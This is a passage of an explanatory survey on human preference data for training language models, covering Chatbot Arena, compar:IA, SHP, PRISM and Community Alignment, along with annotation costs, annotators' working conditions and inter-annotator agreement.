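The ShareLM collection holds over 2.3 million conversations, but the great majority come from existing datasets such as WildChat. Don-Yehiya and colleagues acknowledge that the ShareLM plugin has few users. The plugin also does not cover closed models, which many people prefer for everyday use. Ten people who tested it rated how often they used open models at 2.7 on average, on a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (all the time).

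### Public voting: Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley in 2023, gives people a more immediate reason to take part, because they can use many models, including closed ones, in exchange for their conversations. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one or declares a tie. The site reveals the models' names only afterwards, so a brand's reputation cannot directly influence the vote. The organizers then fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes, with one score for each language model instead of one for each answer, and publish the scores as a leaderboard.

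The project, later renamed LMArena and then Arena, has released its data in batches. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023) contained 33,000 conversations with votes. By then the site had collected 53,000 votes from 19,000 internet addresses, an average of fewer than three per address. By contrast, about 20 people had supplied most of the data in Anthropic's HH-RLHF. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reports more than 240,000 votes. The organizers had released 1.5 million prompts for research by April 2025, according to an anniversary post by LMArena (2025).

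The best-documented batch has about 140,000 conversations from April 17 to July 25, 2025. Each record contains the conversation and one of four results: the first model won, the second won, they tied, or both were bad (LMArena, 2025). The last option serves the same purpose as "neither" in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2. Prompts submitted after the site's redesign in May were in over 100 languages, and slightly more than half were in English.

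After the redesign, visitors could continue a conversation after voting. Two newly chosen models then continued from the winning answer, which another model may have written. About 30% of votes came from these later rounds. Google's Gemini models did worse in them, though the drop was smaller when the earlier answer also came from a Gemini model. A developer who reuses these votes as training pairs is therefore training partly on how well models continue from each other's text.

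Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K* lists 128,287 items and 53 models in this set, under a licence that permits reuse with attribution. It notes that different pairs of models almost never receive the same prompt. In practice, each pair of answers has one vote, from the person who asked, so nobody can measure agreement between voters (κ) or filter out disputed labels as NVIDIA did.

Arena's prompts also reflect its visitors, many of whom are software developers. The 33,000 conversations in the first release include dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. The site limits prompts to 12,000 characters, which excludes work on long documents.

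### Who gets Arena's data

Arena publishes only part of the data it collects, but a company that runs its own model can keep every prompt users send to that model, because Arena's site passes them to the company's servers. A developer whose model runs on someone else's servers can use the public releases or ask Arena for 20% of the data involving that model, including the votes.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, argue that this system favours closed laboratories. They estimated each developer's share of the data from how often its models appeared in votes. OpenAI received 20.4% and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7% and 41 fully open models received 8.9%. They give three reasons for the gap:

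- Arena showed some models far more often. On its busiest day, a model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of votes, compared with 3.3% for the startup Reka.
- Some companies tested many unreleased versions at once. Meta had 27 on the site shortly before it released Llama 4, and each version brought in more prompts.
- Arena retired 89% of fully open models and 87.8% of open-weight ones, but 80% of closed ones.

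Several of these researchers work at Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticize, and they disclose that the study grew out of Cohere's experience on the site.

In its reply, Arena put the share of open models at 40.9% and objected that a figure of 8.8% left out open-weight models such as Llama. The two sides' figures are close, since the open-weight and fully open shares in *The Leaderboard Illusion* add up to 38.6%. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because visitors prefer that. It added that any developer may test as many versions as the site can handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in early 2025, at least twice as many as for OpenAI or xAI. Arena did not address the difference between receiving every prompt and requesting 20% of the data in its reply.

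A related dispute is about the leaderboard, where luck can inflate a company's score if it tests many versions and publishes only the best. Arena estimates the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and says it shrinks as new votes arrive. It also promised to mark some scores as provisional. The programmer Simon Willison had complained that Arena's first responses didn't address selective publication.

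Singh and colleagues also tested how useful the data is for training. They fine-tuned the same 7-billion-parameter base model three times, changing only the share of training examples from Arena, and compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Arena Hard.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena Hard | Score on MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
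| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Arena reasonably objected that Arena Hard is a fixed test without human voters, so the result does not show that a model would rise on the real leaderboard. The experiment also used SFT, so it measures the value of Arena's conversations as training examples and gives little evidence about the value of the votes as preference labels. Still, a company that sees this month's prompts has some advance knowledge of next month's, because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January.

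Arena has since become a business, which has raised the stakes. In January 2026, it announced a $150 million investment, when its annualized revenue was $30 million. In June, *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported that paid evaluations had raised this to $100 million. In October, Arena raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). The company became known for public voting, but it now also measures factual accuracy and how well models carry out longer tasks.

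### A government arena: compar:IA

The French government runs a similar site as a public service. The Ministry of Culture and the state's digital agency opened it in October 2024 because little open preference data existed in French (Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues, 2026, *compar:IA*). By February 7, 2026, it had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes and reactions, with about 89% of the data in French. Visitors can vote on a whole conversation or react to individual messages.

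Participants receive no pay, points or badges and need no account. Many arrive through schools and universities, which probably helps explain why science, technology and education are the topics of about a third of the prompts. PIX, a national platform for digital skills, expected more than 1.5 million students to use the site in 2026. Participants see an estimate of the electricity each answer used, but only after they vote.

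The project publishes its data continuously. A language model first checks each conversation for personal information, and the project withholds the whole conversation if the model finds any. This removes about 5% of conversations. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) describes the combined release of July 2026, which has 641,277 conversation turns and roughly 208,000 human reactions, including 137,293 French votes with a clear winner. In 19% of the votes with a winner, the visitor had chosen which two models to compare. This may weaken the blinding, because the visitor knew which names to expect.

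The data has an open licence, but developers may only analyse, and not train on, the answers from closed models and some open-weight ones. In February 2026, 29 of the 104 models on the site were closed. If the site had paired all 104 evenly, only about 52% of the pairs would have contained no closed model, and excluding the restricted open-weight models would reduce that share further. Developers can still use the prompts to generate new answers, but the votes do not apply to those answers.

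Termignon and colleagues list other limitations. The site records nothing about its visitors, so nobody can compare the preferences of different age groups or reweight the votes to match the population. Visitors know that their prompts may become public, which discourages questions about confidential work. Some may vote without reading both answers, or favour a model because it responded faster. At first, open-weight models ran without a system prompt (instructions that a developer adds before the user's message), while closed models usually had one, so some early votes partly reflect the effect of these instructions.

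### Reddit votes: Stanford Human Preferences

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) draws on votes that people had already cast on Reddit, so it needed no recruited participants. According to Stanford's dataset card, it contains 385,563 preference pairs from 18 subreddits, Reddit's topic forums, on subjects from cooking to legal advice. Each pair consists of two comments that answer the same question.

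A comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, plus 1. Earlier comments have more time to collect votes, so SHP includes a pair only when the later comment has the higher score. For example, if one comment appears at 9 am and reaches 40 points, and another appears at noon and reaches 55, SHP labels the second as preferred. If the 55-point comment had appeared first, SHP would leave the pair out, because the higher score might only reflect the extra time.

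As a side effect of this rule, the preferred comment is always the later one. Its writer could read the earlier answer and correct it or add what it lacked. A reward model trained on these pairs might learn to recognize both late replies and helpful ones. An excellent early answer can never be preferred to a weaker later one in the data, however many votes it receives.

The timing rule does not remove herding either. Reddit users can see a comment's score, and a high score attracts more upvotes, so a few chance votes can produce a large lead. SHP's creators warn that voters acting independently might have chosen differently. An upvote may mean that a reader found a comment useful, agreed with it or enjoyed it, and most voters do not check facts. The subreddit for history questions is an exception, since its moderators are strict and expect sources.

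Popular posts can dominate the data. A post with 50 comments has 1,225 possible pairs, though the timing rule and other filters remove most of them. The creators suggest using at most five pairs per post, and only pairs where the winner's score is at least twice the loser's. In their test on cooking questions, training on this smaller set gave better predictions on most held-out pairs. A reward model with 3 billion parameters, trained on SHP and the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, predicted 72.8% of the test preferences correctly. A model trained on one subreddit does poorly on unrelated ones.

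People wrote the answers in SHP, as in OpenAssistant, so the pairs are off-policy for any language model. SHP excludes adult content and is of little use for recognizing harmful answers. Its preferences come from Reddit users, who are disproportionately male and from wealthy, English-speaking countries. A successor, Stanford NLP's *SHP-2*, adds data from the question-and-answer network StackExchange and has between one and ten million rows.

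### Surveys of a known population: PRISM

PRISM was designed to link judgments to detailed descriptions of the people who made them, which none of the collections described so far can do for most of their judgments. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through Prolific, a website for paid research studies. Participants earned £9 an hour and took 70 minutes on average.

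Participants first completed a survey about their background, their values and how they thought an AI model should behave. The researchers then asked each person to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them, and two on a controversial topic. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening prompt. The participant rated each answer by moving a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that the participant could not see. The highest-rated model continued the conversation, giving two answers to rate at each later turn.

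Kirk and colleagues deliberately did not define a good answer because they wanted to record disagreement, whereas NVIDIA had told its annotators which qualities mattered most. The ratings also show how strongly someone preferred an answer, though one person may give a 70 where another with the same opinion gives a 50. Each rating has an anonymous identifier for the person who gave it, so other researchers can study individuals. *PRISM-X* (2026), for example, uses the data to tune models to particular people.

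PRISM includes samples of 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States, matched to the census by age, gender and ethnicity. Elsewhere, the researchers set quotas to give world regions similar weight. The participants were still disproportionately white, Western and educated, and all spoke English. The researchers told the models to keep answers to 50 words or fewer so that length would not sway the ratings. A model trained on PRISM would therefore learn little about the long answers that people often want from an assistant.

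### Community Alignment and the choice of answers

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* introduced Meta's Community Alignment dataset, a larger project with the same aim. The dataset resembles the paid collections more than PRISM does, because Meta hired annotators through a labelling platform at $28 to $90 an hour. Its distinguishing feature is an effort to balance age, gender and ethnicity in five countries, although only 2,215 of its annotators belong to the balanced subsets.

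| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Participants | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Countries with matched samples | UK, US | US, France, Italy, Brazil, India |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Prompts judged by at least 10 people | none | 2,582 |

Meta's researchers argue that recruiting varied people is not enough if the answers they choose between are all alike. When someone writes that they are struggling with a loss, for example, some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others a secular one. If every answer offered is secular, the choices can't show that anyone would have preferred a religious one.

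To see how common this problem is, they had the polling company YouGov survey nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the same five countries. Participants chose among answers that researchers had prepared to express different values, such as religious tradition or individual freedom. Preferences varied widely within each country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, their answers clustered around secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences.

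The proposed remedy for similar answers is to ask one model for all of them at once, with the instruction to write "four responses that represent diverse values". Each answer then makes a similar one less likely. An answer reflecting traditional values appeared in 15% of sets of four with ordinary sampling and in 60% with this method. In Community Alignment, annotators chose among three answers produced this way and one ordinary answer from Llama.

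The researchers also trained models on PRISM's prompts, some with ordinary answers and others with varied ones. A language model simulated a person with particular values and chose the preferred answer in each set. Models fine-tuned on ordinary answers expressed those values better than the original model in only about half of comparisons, which is close to chance. Models fine-tuned on varied answers did so in roughly 70% to 90%. The same language model labelled the data and judged the results, so the experiment shows that varied answers make values easier to learn, but not how well training works with real people's less consistent choices. A drawback of the method is that annotators spend time comparing answers the model would rarely give on its own.

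*PLURAL* (2026), a newer dataset on values in different countries, criticizes PRISM as extremely Western and uses Community Alignment as a comparison. Without the prompts that Meta supplied, Community Alignment has 53,988 rows from India and 32,648 from Brazil, compared with about 18,000 for each country in PLURAL.

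## Contracts and prices: what preference data costs and why it goes out of date

Developers rarely publish what they pay for preference data, so outsiders have to rely on a few buyers' accounts, rough estimates in research papers, and reporting on the companies that hire annotators. These sources agree that human labels usually cost much more than model labels, but their estimates for one human comparison range from $0.10 to about $7.

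### A small contract

Lambert gives the most detailed public account of buying preference data. A small contract costs about $500,000 and typically delivers data in weekly batches over six weeks.

The buyer must first find a data company willing to take the job. These companies have more demand than their annotators can meet, so they favour large budgets and well-known brands, and a newcomer may have to wait. Some give discounts on the first batches to win repeat business. The two sides then agree on written instructions and a schedule. Buyers must book work in popular subjects such as mathematics and code weeks ahead, and often can't postpone it because the data company has already assigned its annotators.

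Buyer and vendor use the first batches to settle what they want and how to get it, and the buyer throws away much of this early data. By the fourth or fifth week, new batches should visibly improve the model. This requires the buyer to train on each batch as it arrives, so that it can tell the vendor what to change. *Futures of the data foundry business model*, an article in Lambert's newsletter Interconnects, describes a less successful purchase at the AI company Hugging Face. The team was buying human preferences for the first time and saw no meaningful gains on its tests. In the last weeks, it had to keep collecting comparisons of answers from models it had little confidence in.

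The default terms often forbid the buyer from publishing the data, which helps explain why so little preference data is open. A developer that wants to release its data has to notice the clause and negotiate it away. Lambert also reports that some companies delivered what they had promised only after customers threatened legal or financial action.

### Larger budgets

Interconnects' *Alignment-as-a-service*, from early 2024, estimates that Meta paid $6 million to $10 million for Llama 2's 1.4 million comparisons, or about $4 to $7 each. At that price, a $500,000 contract would buy roughly 70,000 to 120,000 comparisons. Meta did not disclose what it paid. The estimate is extrapolated from the price per comparison in other contracts, so it is not independent evidence of what a comparison costs.

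Some people have tried to estimate spending on human data from the revenue of the companies that supply it. Scale AI's annualized revenue grew from about $250 million in early 2022 to $750 million in late 2023, mostly from commercial customers. In *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, ddkang added up the estimated 2024 revenues of several such companies. The total was about 3.1 times the computing cost of training six leading models of that year. This ratio probably overstates the cost of data for any one model, because the revenue includes work for other customers and products, while the computing cost covers only those six models and leaves out failed experiments.

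### Published prices per label

Most prices in research papers are estimates, and many of them are old. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), which compares human labels with AI feedback, shows how researchers build one. Google Cloud's annotation service charged about $0.11 per 50 words for classification. A Reddit post with two candidate summaries averaged 304 words, so the researchers estimated the price of a human label as

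304 / 50 × $0.11 = $0.67

For GPT-4, they counted 830 tokens of input and 61 of output. They ran each comparison twice, with the summaries in both orders, because language models can favour an answer because of its position. Both runs together cost $0.06. The estimate leaves out the cost of training annotators, the higher price of experts, and the work of setting up the model. It also assumes that choosing between two summaries costs the same as classifying a text of equal length.

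Later papers often borrow or assume a price for human annotation. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) takes its figure from a 2021 paper. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) divides a lower bound on the cost of a 2022 data collection by the number of samples. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) assumes three minutes of work at $15 an hour. Two other papers give prices for their own projects. *HRLAIF* (2024) had three people judge each pair, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) used fewer than 20 trained annotators.

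| Source | Human price per pair | Model price per pair |
|---|---|---|
| *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* | $0.75 | $0.05 |
| *RLAIF vs. RLHF* | $0.67 | $0.06 |
| *HRLAIF* | ¥6.3 for three judgments | ¥0.32 for all 36 pairs from one prompt |
| *Balancing the Budget* | $0.50 to $1.00 | $0.001 to $0.01 |
| *Skywork-Reward-V2* | $0.10 to $0.70 | not given |
| *Human or Synthetic?* | $1.30 to $1.55 | $0.01 to $0.02, including the answers |

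Even first-hand cost figures can be inconsistent. At ¥6.3 a pair, the 36 pairs in *HRLAIF* would cost ¥227, but the paper reports about ¥150. Either figure is more than 450 times the price of labelling the same prompt with GPT-3.5.

Skywork's annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 in total. At the prices in the table, they would have cost between $8,000 and $82,000. The $500,000 in Lambert's contract would buy a similar number at the Llama 2 price. Skywork took nine months instead of six weeks, and its figure may leave out management costs that a vendor would charge for.

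Research on other kinds of labelling gives more current prices. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), labelling a TikTok comment for hate speech cost $0.083 with a human and $0.001 with GPT-5.2. Comparing two chatbot answers takes longer than judging a short comment, so a human comparison would cost more than $0.083.

Model labels are sometimes more expensive. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), a study of labelling opinions in text, paid crowdworkers £0.41 (about $0.55) for three judgments of each example. It estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro would cost $0.36 per example, assuming about 10,000 tokens each, while a model running on the researchers' own hardware would cost at most $0.0025. A developer who wants the strongest available judge to reason at length may therefore save little compared with hiring crowdworkers.

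Where model labels are cheap, researchers can also afford to repeat an experiment with different prompts or instructions. Lambert credits synthetic data with spreading RLHF beyond the largest laboratories for this reason, though those laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Controlled experiments have tested whether the cheaper labels train equally good models.

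### The cost of a usable pair

Collecting several judgments of each pair and filtering out disputed pairs, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2, raises the cost of each pair that remains:

cost per usable pair = price per judgment × judgments per task / share of tasks kept

If one judgment costs $0.67, the 2023 estimate from *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, and the filter removes a third of tasks, then three judgments per task cost $2.01, or $3.02 per usable pair. Five judgments cost $3.35 per task, or $5.03 per usable pair. At these rates, a dataset the size of HelpSteer3-Preference, with 40,476 pairs, would cost between $122,000 and $203,000.

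The price per judgment matters most. Meta paid $28 to $90 an hour for its Community Alignment dataset. If a judgment takes three minutes, it costs $1.40 to $4.50, and by the same calculation a usable pair costs $6.30 to $33.75. At the top of that range, 40,476 pairs would cost almost $1.4 million. These figures exclude prompts, model answers, written guidelines and the vendor's margin.

Buyers also pay for annotators whose work they later reject. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), researchers asked people whether "they" was singular or plural in example texts. Crowdworkers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers had to pay everyone and kept only some workers' answers, so 100 usable examples cost $93.33. Carefully recruited local students cost less, at $68.75 per 100 usable examples.

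### Why a bought dataset loses value

A preference dataset starts to go out of date when the model changes, because its comparisons cover fewer of the kinds of answers the model now writes. Meta kept buying new batches for Llama 2 partly for this reason. If a team isn't ready to train when its data arrives, the data may be out of date before the team uses it.

The prompts last longer, but a new model's answers to them need new labels. Interconnects describes this need for new labels as the main obstacle to a business that would buy $20 million of data once and sell it to many developers. Lambert says example answers for SFT keep their value better because they do not need to come from the model being trained.

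Facts and standards change too. Alex Ratner, head of the data company Snorkel AI, says in *The hidden reason AI costs are soaring* (Goldman, 2024) that customers must relabel their data over time to keep it current.

### The RewardBench 2 experiment

*RewardBench 2* (2025) provides some evidence on how well preference training transfers between models. It is mainly a benchmark for reward models, which in most of its tasks must pick the one correct answer out of four. The researchers also trained their own reward models and used 17 of them for reinforcement learning with PPO. Every run started from the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of the Allen Institute for AI's Tülu 3 and used prompts from Tülu 3's preference data.

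The reward models differed mainly in their starting model and training data. Some started from a version of Tülu 3, others from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. The researchers trained them on Tülu 3's preference mix (270,000 pairs), a smaller mix from the company Skywork (80,000 pairs), or both. They also trained three on Tülu pairs with flipped labels, to see what bad reward models would do.

| Reward model starts from | Preference data | Reward models | RewardBench 2 score | Language model after PPO | Picking the best of 16 answers |
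|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 | Tülu, or Tülu and Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 59.5–60.7 | 48.0–53.8 |
| Llama Instruct | Tülu, or Tülu and Skywork | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.5–56.4 | 54.7–56.4 |
| Tülu 3 | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 57.0–58.5 | 49.2–50.0 |
| Tülu 3 | Tülu with flipped labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 38.0–56.4 | 20.8–49.8 |

The last two columns are averages over sets of standard tests. The language model scored 54.1 before PPO. Reward models from its own family raised this score by five to seven points, even when they did only moderately well on the benchmark. The Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores but raised the language model's score by at most 2.3 points. One of them, with a benchmark score of 72.9, produced a language model that scored 54.5. A reward model trained on flipped labels, with a benchmark score of only 21.9, produced one that scored almost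 the same, 54.2.

The Llama-based reward models were nevertheless the best at choosing among 16 finished answers from the Tülu model, so they could evidently judge its text. The problem appeared only when their scores were used in training, which changes the model's answers. The experiment does not establish why. The researchers found that reward models slightly favour text from their own family. Repeating the Llama-based runs with a weaker penalty for drift did not close the gap.

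Lambert cites this work as evidence that on-policy preference data works better than popular datasets with answers from many models, but the experiment doesn't test that directly. The Llama-based reward models learned from the same pairs as the successful ones, so the data can't explain their poor results. The Tülu mix itself contains answers from many models, as well as some from the Tülu SFT model.

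The two runs with Skywork data alone are better evidence about datasets. They ended one to four points below the matched runs, which the researchers attribute to the different prompts. But Skywork's mix is also less than a third as large, and its answers come from other sources. Adding it to the Tülu data did no visible harm. Every model in the experiment descends from Llama 3.1, and GPT-4o labelled the Tülu pairs, so the results may not hold for less closely related models or for human labels.

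For open developers, sharing a dataset is safer than sharing only a reward model, because another team can use the pairs to train a reward model from its own SFT model. One pass over the data with an 8-billion-parameter model took 64 GPU hours, a trivial cost beside a $500,000 contract. The team should still check that the shared prompts resemble its own, and may need to add new comparisons. It can't check the prompts or extend the dataset if the reward model is published without its data.

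### From general crowds to specialists

As models have improved, the data companies have hired people with more expertise. Matt Shumer, head of the startup Otherside AI, told Goldman in 2024 that the data his company needed had gone from middle-school level to expert level in about two years. The founder of CareYaya, a platform for elder care, said that its labelling costs had risen by 40% in one year because the work required specialist knowledge.

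The tasks have also changed. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"), a 2026 feature on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, explains that models trained on simple ratings had become good at sounding clever but remained unreliable. A program can check whether code runs, but not whether a financial analysis or an advertisement is good. AI companies therefore pay professionals to write ideal answers and detailed grading criteria, and a single task can take hours.

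Advertised pay varies widely. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that rate for a civil rights attorney. *The AI Training Rate Card*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, listed 3,988 open roles with an hourly rate on December 4, 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the median offer to US residents was $300 an hour at one company and $24 at another. These are advertised rates, and much of the work isn't comparing answers, so they don't translate directly into a price for preference pairs. At $400 an hour, a comparison that took a lawyer three minutes would cost $20.

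### Annotators' pay and conditions

Many annotators earn far less. CWA's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by an American union and the organization TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States. Their median wage was $15 an hour, for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight, but only 30% said they received pay for that time. Eight unpaid hours would reduce the median worker's real wage to about $12. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, CWA found. The survey is small, and the union has an interest in the findings, but reports from elsewhere describe similar problems:

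- Workers in several countries told AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* that Outlier, a subsidiary of Scale AI, left most training and meetings unpaid. Counting those hours, one in Portugal estimated earning about $4 an hour and one in the United States less than $5.
- In November 2025, the data company Mercor closed a project with thousands of workers, who had earned $21 an hour, and offered them similar work at $16, according to Ngo (2025), in *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*. Mercor's chief executive had said two months earlier that its average rate was $95, against about $30 at its rivals, Business Insider reported.
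- SOMO, a research organization, cites media reports from September 2025 that raters working on Google's Gemini models lost their jobs at the contractor GlobalLogic after raising concerns about pay and conditions. In January 2026, workers at Covalen in Dublin, which provides AI training services to Meta, went on strike.

The better-paid work can be just as insecure. One writer in the 凤凰网 feature had to install monitoring software to work for Mercor. The company paused the project two days after she started and soon cancelled it. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed. In April 2026, *Workers sue $10 billion AI startup for collecting and exposing personal data* (Bindley, 2026) reported a lawsuit over Mercor's handling of its contractors' information.

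### Pay, time pressure and label quality

There is little evidence that low pay and haste produce worse labels, though it is plausible. The complaints in CWA's report include time pressure, unclear evaluation criteria and inadequate training, which could all cause errors, but the survey did not measure work quality. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, the students cost more per example than the crowdworkers, and the paper's figures imply that the students were right about 81% of the time, compared with 69% for the crowdworkers. The researchers had also recruited the students more carefully, so the difference can't be attributed to pay. A proper test would randomly assign similar annotators to different rates or time limits and compare their labels on the same pairs.

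Reading time sets a rough limit on how quickly annotators can label. The post and two summaries in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* averaged 304 words, which take more than a minute to read at an ordinary pace. Skywork's fastest labels took ten seconds. That may be enough for a short pair or an obviously bad answer, but not for checking a long answer for errors. Annotators in a hurry may also let a language model choose for them. Interconnects warns that buyers find it increasingly hard to be sure that a vendor's human data does not come partly from a model. If it does, they are paying human prices for AI feedback.

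## Agreement studies: how often annotators choose the same answer, and what errors do to training

In most preference collections, two annotators who judge the same pair of answers disagree a quarter to a third of the time. Some of these disagreements are mistakes, and others are differences of taste. The effect of mistakes on training depends on how many there are and whether they are random or tend to favour the same kind of answer.

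### Agreement rates compared

Ouyang and colleagues report that the contractors who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so screening did not visibly raise agreement.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that HH-RLHF's crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers on 63% of about 320 pairs. The researchers suspected that this was a poor sample, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set. But agreement was even lower in a later study, *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), in which 50 people judged HH-RLHF pairs again and matched the published labels 56.1% of the time.

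Other studies measured agreement in different ways. OpenAI's *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) had annotators pick from four texts, while its successor, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), used pairs. *Safe RLHF* (2023) and *RMB* (2024) measured agreement on helpfulness and safety separately. *HREF* (2024) compared each of four university graduates with the other three. *TaP* (Jin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) had three doctoral students judge 300 pairs in Chinese. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) reports weighted κ, which counts large disagreements more heavily, for NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 ratings. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calculated weighted κ for HelpSteer2 and for MultiPref, a set of about 10,000 pairs.

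| Collection | Who is compared | Measure | Agreement | Filtering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | training annotators | percentage | 72.6% | none reported |
| OpenAI summaries, 2020 | annotators | percentage | 72% | "no preference" left out |
| OpenAI summaries, 2019 | annotators and researchers | percentage, four options | 46% | none reported |
| HH-RLHF | crowdworkers and researchers | percentage | about 63% | weakest preferences left out |
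| HH-RLHF | new annotators and published labels | percentage | 56.1% | weakest preferences left out |
| Safe RLHF, helpfulness / safety | crowdworkers | percentage | 69.0% / 66.5% | none reported |
| RMB, helpfulness / harmlessness | students | percentage | 70% / 86% | none reported |
| HREF | each annotator and the other three | percentage | 67.0% | none reported |
| TaP | doctoral students | percentage, ties allowed | 77–80% | none reported |
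| MultiPref | annotators | weighted κ | 0.27 | before |
| HelpSteer2, ratings | annotators | weighted κ | 0.47, then 0.79 | before, then after |
| HelpSteer2, preferences inferred from ratings | annotators | weighted κ | 0.39 | before |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | annotators | weighted κ | 0.49, then 0.88 | before, then after |

These figures can't be used to rank annotators, partly because the number of options differs. With four options, chance agreement is 25%, so 46% agreement corresponds to a κ of 0.28. With two options, 72% corresponds to 0.44. The two OpenAI projects are therefore closer after correcting for chance than in raw agreement. In TaP, κ could be from 0.53 to 0.70, depending on how often the students declared a tie.

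The difficulty of the pairs also affects agreement. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient annotators on the closest pairs to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. The wording of the question can also affect it. When the *Safe RLHF* researchers asked for one overall preference instead of separate judgments of helpfulness and safety, agreement fell to 61.65%.

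Filtering raises measured agreement the most. HelpSteer2's helpfulness ratings started at a κ of 0.465. NVIDIA and its vendor then clarified the guidelines, removed untrusted annotators, and kept only the three closest ratings for each answer, which raised κ to 0.706. Dropping the answers that annotators still disagreed on raised it to 0.791. The final dataset leaves out about half of the ratings. Clearer guidelines may have improved the labels, but the figures do not separate this from the effect of discarding ratings that disagreed.

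Agreement can be converted into an error rate under strong assumptions. Suppose every pair has one right answer, and each annotator independently picks the wrong one with probability ε. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = (1 − ε)² + ε²

Agreement of 73% then implies that 16% of labels are wrong, and 63% implies about 25%. But if the researchers in the HH-RLHF check were always right, the crowdworkers' error rate would be 37%. If some pairs have no right answer, part of the disagreement is not error.

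### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual labels behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, including those that NVIDIA had filtered out. Each MultiPref pair has four labels, two from ordinary crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field, according to *ResponseRank* (2025). Zhang and colleagues counted a pair as disputed if annotators preferred different answers, unless every annotator had only a slight preference or saw a tie. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs were disputed. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, each answer had at least one annotator who thought it significantly better.

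The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded possible reasons the annotators disagreed. One pair can have several reasons, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with more than one reasonable reading | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Taste, mostly in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
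| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal because the model says it is unable | 4% | 4% |
| One answer complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| False statements or other errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

One HelpSteer2 prompt is "Pretend you are a postgresql server". The first answer describes the database software in the first person, and the second imitates the software by printing a command prompt. Both are reasonable interpretations of the request. In a MultiPref pair about whether gold or silver makes a better gift, one answer has 356 words and the other has 53.

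Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences, since length, technical level, an unclear prompt or similar factors played a part in over 75% of them. Their conclusion probably understates the share of mistakes, because the researchers could see how the answers differed but not why an annotator chose one. If someone clicked carelessly on a pair with one long and one short answer, the disagreement would look like a difference in preferred length. People also contradict themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), annotators who had slightly preferred an answer chose it again three days later only 58.6% of the time.

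Data on how annotators read could help distinguish careless labels from real differences of opinion. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded annotators' reading paths through the answers. Annotators tended to skip the ends of answers, but those who read less did not disagree more. Agreement was higher when annotators reread text and lower when their paths were long and looping. Such paths may be a sign of uncertainty.

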